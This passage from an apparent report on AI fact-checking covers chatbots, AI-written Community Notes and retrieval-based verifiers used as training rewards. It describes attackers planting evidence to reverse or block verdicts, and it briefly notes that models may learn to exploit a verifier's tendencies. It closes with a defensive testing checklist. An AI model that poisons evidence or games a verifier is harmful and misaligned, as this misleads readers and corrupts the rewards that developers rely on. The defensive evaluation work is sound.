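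*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) tested a live chatbot on headlines from the previous six months. The paper contrasts its results with the earlier failure to help, and suggests that the live conversation, newer headlines and web search may explain the difference. But in both studies, wrong verdicts significantly influenced people's beliefs. A better chatbot can therefore help readers more on average and still mislead them whenever an attacker reverses its verdict.

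NPR's 2026 test of chatbots on known propaganda supports letting automated fact-checkers answer directly on well-covered claims, if the answers link to their sources and mention serious conflicts. The test doesn't support relying on an unreviewed "true" or "false" for a recent or thinly covered claim that someone has a motive to target.

### Writing notes on social platforms

X's Community Notes lets users write notes on misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X displays those that earn a "helpful" status. X has also opened the system to AI writers. Li and Bakker describe their study, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, as the first field test of notes written by a language model on a live platform. Earlier tests had relied on benchmarks or paid raters.

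The shortage of notes is a good argument for trying AI writers. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, 84.4% had no note, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. AI writers could also save time, since on posts with a note, the typical first note came half an hour after the first request to Grok.

Human raters can reject a bad draft, a check that a direct answer lacks. But they judge whether a note is helpful, and a clear note that cites a planted page may seem very helpful to someone who doesn't open the link. Ratings therefore can't replace a test with planted evidence. Raters may also have less time for each note if AI writers produce many more of them.

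X doesn't display notes that say a post is accurate, so an attacker can protect a false post just by keeping the AI writer from reaching a verdict. To discredit a true post, the attacker has to get a false "misleading" note written and rated helpful. A builder should therefore measure how often attacks reverse the verdict on true posts and how often they prevent a correct verdict on false ones. The evidence supports using AI to draft notes that people review and can later withdraw, but not publishing them automatically.

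### Scoring and rewarding other models

Developers also use retrieval-based verifiers to score other models' answers, since nobody can read millions of answers by hand. They can then use the scores as rewards in training.

Hossain and colleagues show how such a scorer can be useful. Their automated judge found an unsupported or contradicted statement in 33.1% of answers, and a human audit of 200 responses raised the estimate to 34.8%. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing two systems whose scores differ by ten points. But this is another average, so it is weak evidence of how the judge performs on claims that an attacker chooses.

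Some older scorers are especially vulnerable to planted evidence. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues point out that FActScore and SAFE, two methods for scoring long answers, treat everything retrieved as a single reference. A statement may then count as supported if any one document supports it, even when others contradict it. With one planted report, an answer could get credit for saying that Harnwick banned leaf blowers, even if the minutes contradict it.

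Planted evidence can do more harm when automated verdicts are used as training rewards. If a model practises a question a thousand times, one planted page can cause the same false answer to be rewarded on every attempt, and the model may keep repeating it after the page is gone. Training can also teach a model to exploit a verifier's tendencies, such as relying on source labels. None of these studies tested a reward based on a poisoned evidence pool, so the size of the effect is unknown.

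*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys AI systems that do research and argues that their results are most trustworthy when an outside check decides which ones count. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check every step mechanically. A retrieval-based verifier is a weaker check because outsiders may be able to edit its evidence. It is reasonable to use one to compare models on a fixed, reviewed collection of documents. Developers who use its verdicts as training rewards should also withhold credit when good sources conflict, and regularly compare the scores with human judgments that the model never sees in training.

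### An acceptance checklist

The person who approves the system should write down the intended use and the pass marks before seeing any results. Otherwise it's easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing number is good enough.

| Check | How to run it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clean claims | Run true and false claims twice with nothing planted, in the mix the service expects | Wrong verdicts of each kind, and changes between runs |
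| Context share | Put one, three and five false passages among ten, using at least one carefully made set | Reversal and failure rates in both directions, and how many refutations the verifier read |
| One-sided evidence | Supply only true passages that leave out the deciding fact | How often the system answers "supported" |
| Abstention | Compare clean and planted evidence | How often the system abstains, and how often a person agrees that it should |
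| Logged sources | Ask someone outside the team to reconstruct 50 verdicts from the logs | Missing queries, passages, addresses, retrieval dates or model versions |
| Route to a person | Send test claims through the real queue at a busy time | Waiting time, verdicts overturned, and what users see while they wait |

A system that runs its own searches needs the context-share test for each query. The test should also include recent claims with little coverage, even if they are harder to collect.

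The pass marks determine how many claims the tester needs. If no verdict reverses in n independent tests, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about

3 / n

with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes 300 claims without a single reversal.

A system should not be approved to publish verdicts without review if its verdicts are often reversed when one passage in ten is planted, however accurate it is overall. A newsroom that uses the system only to sort claims can accept a higher reversal rate if its staff still see the important claims.

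Approval should lapse whenever the builder changes the model, the instructions, the search engine or the list of sources. Someone on duty also needs the authority to withdraw a verdict, or stop automated verdicts on a whole topic, as soon as they see signs of an attack in the logs.
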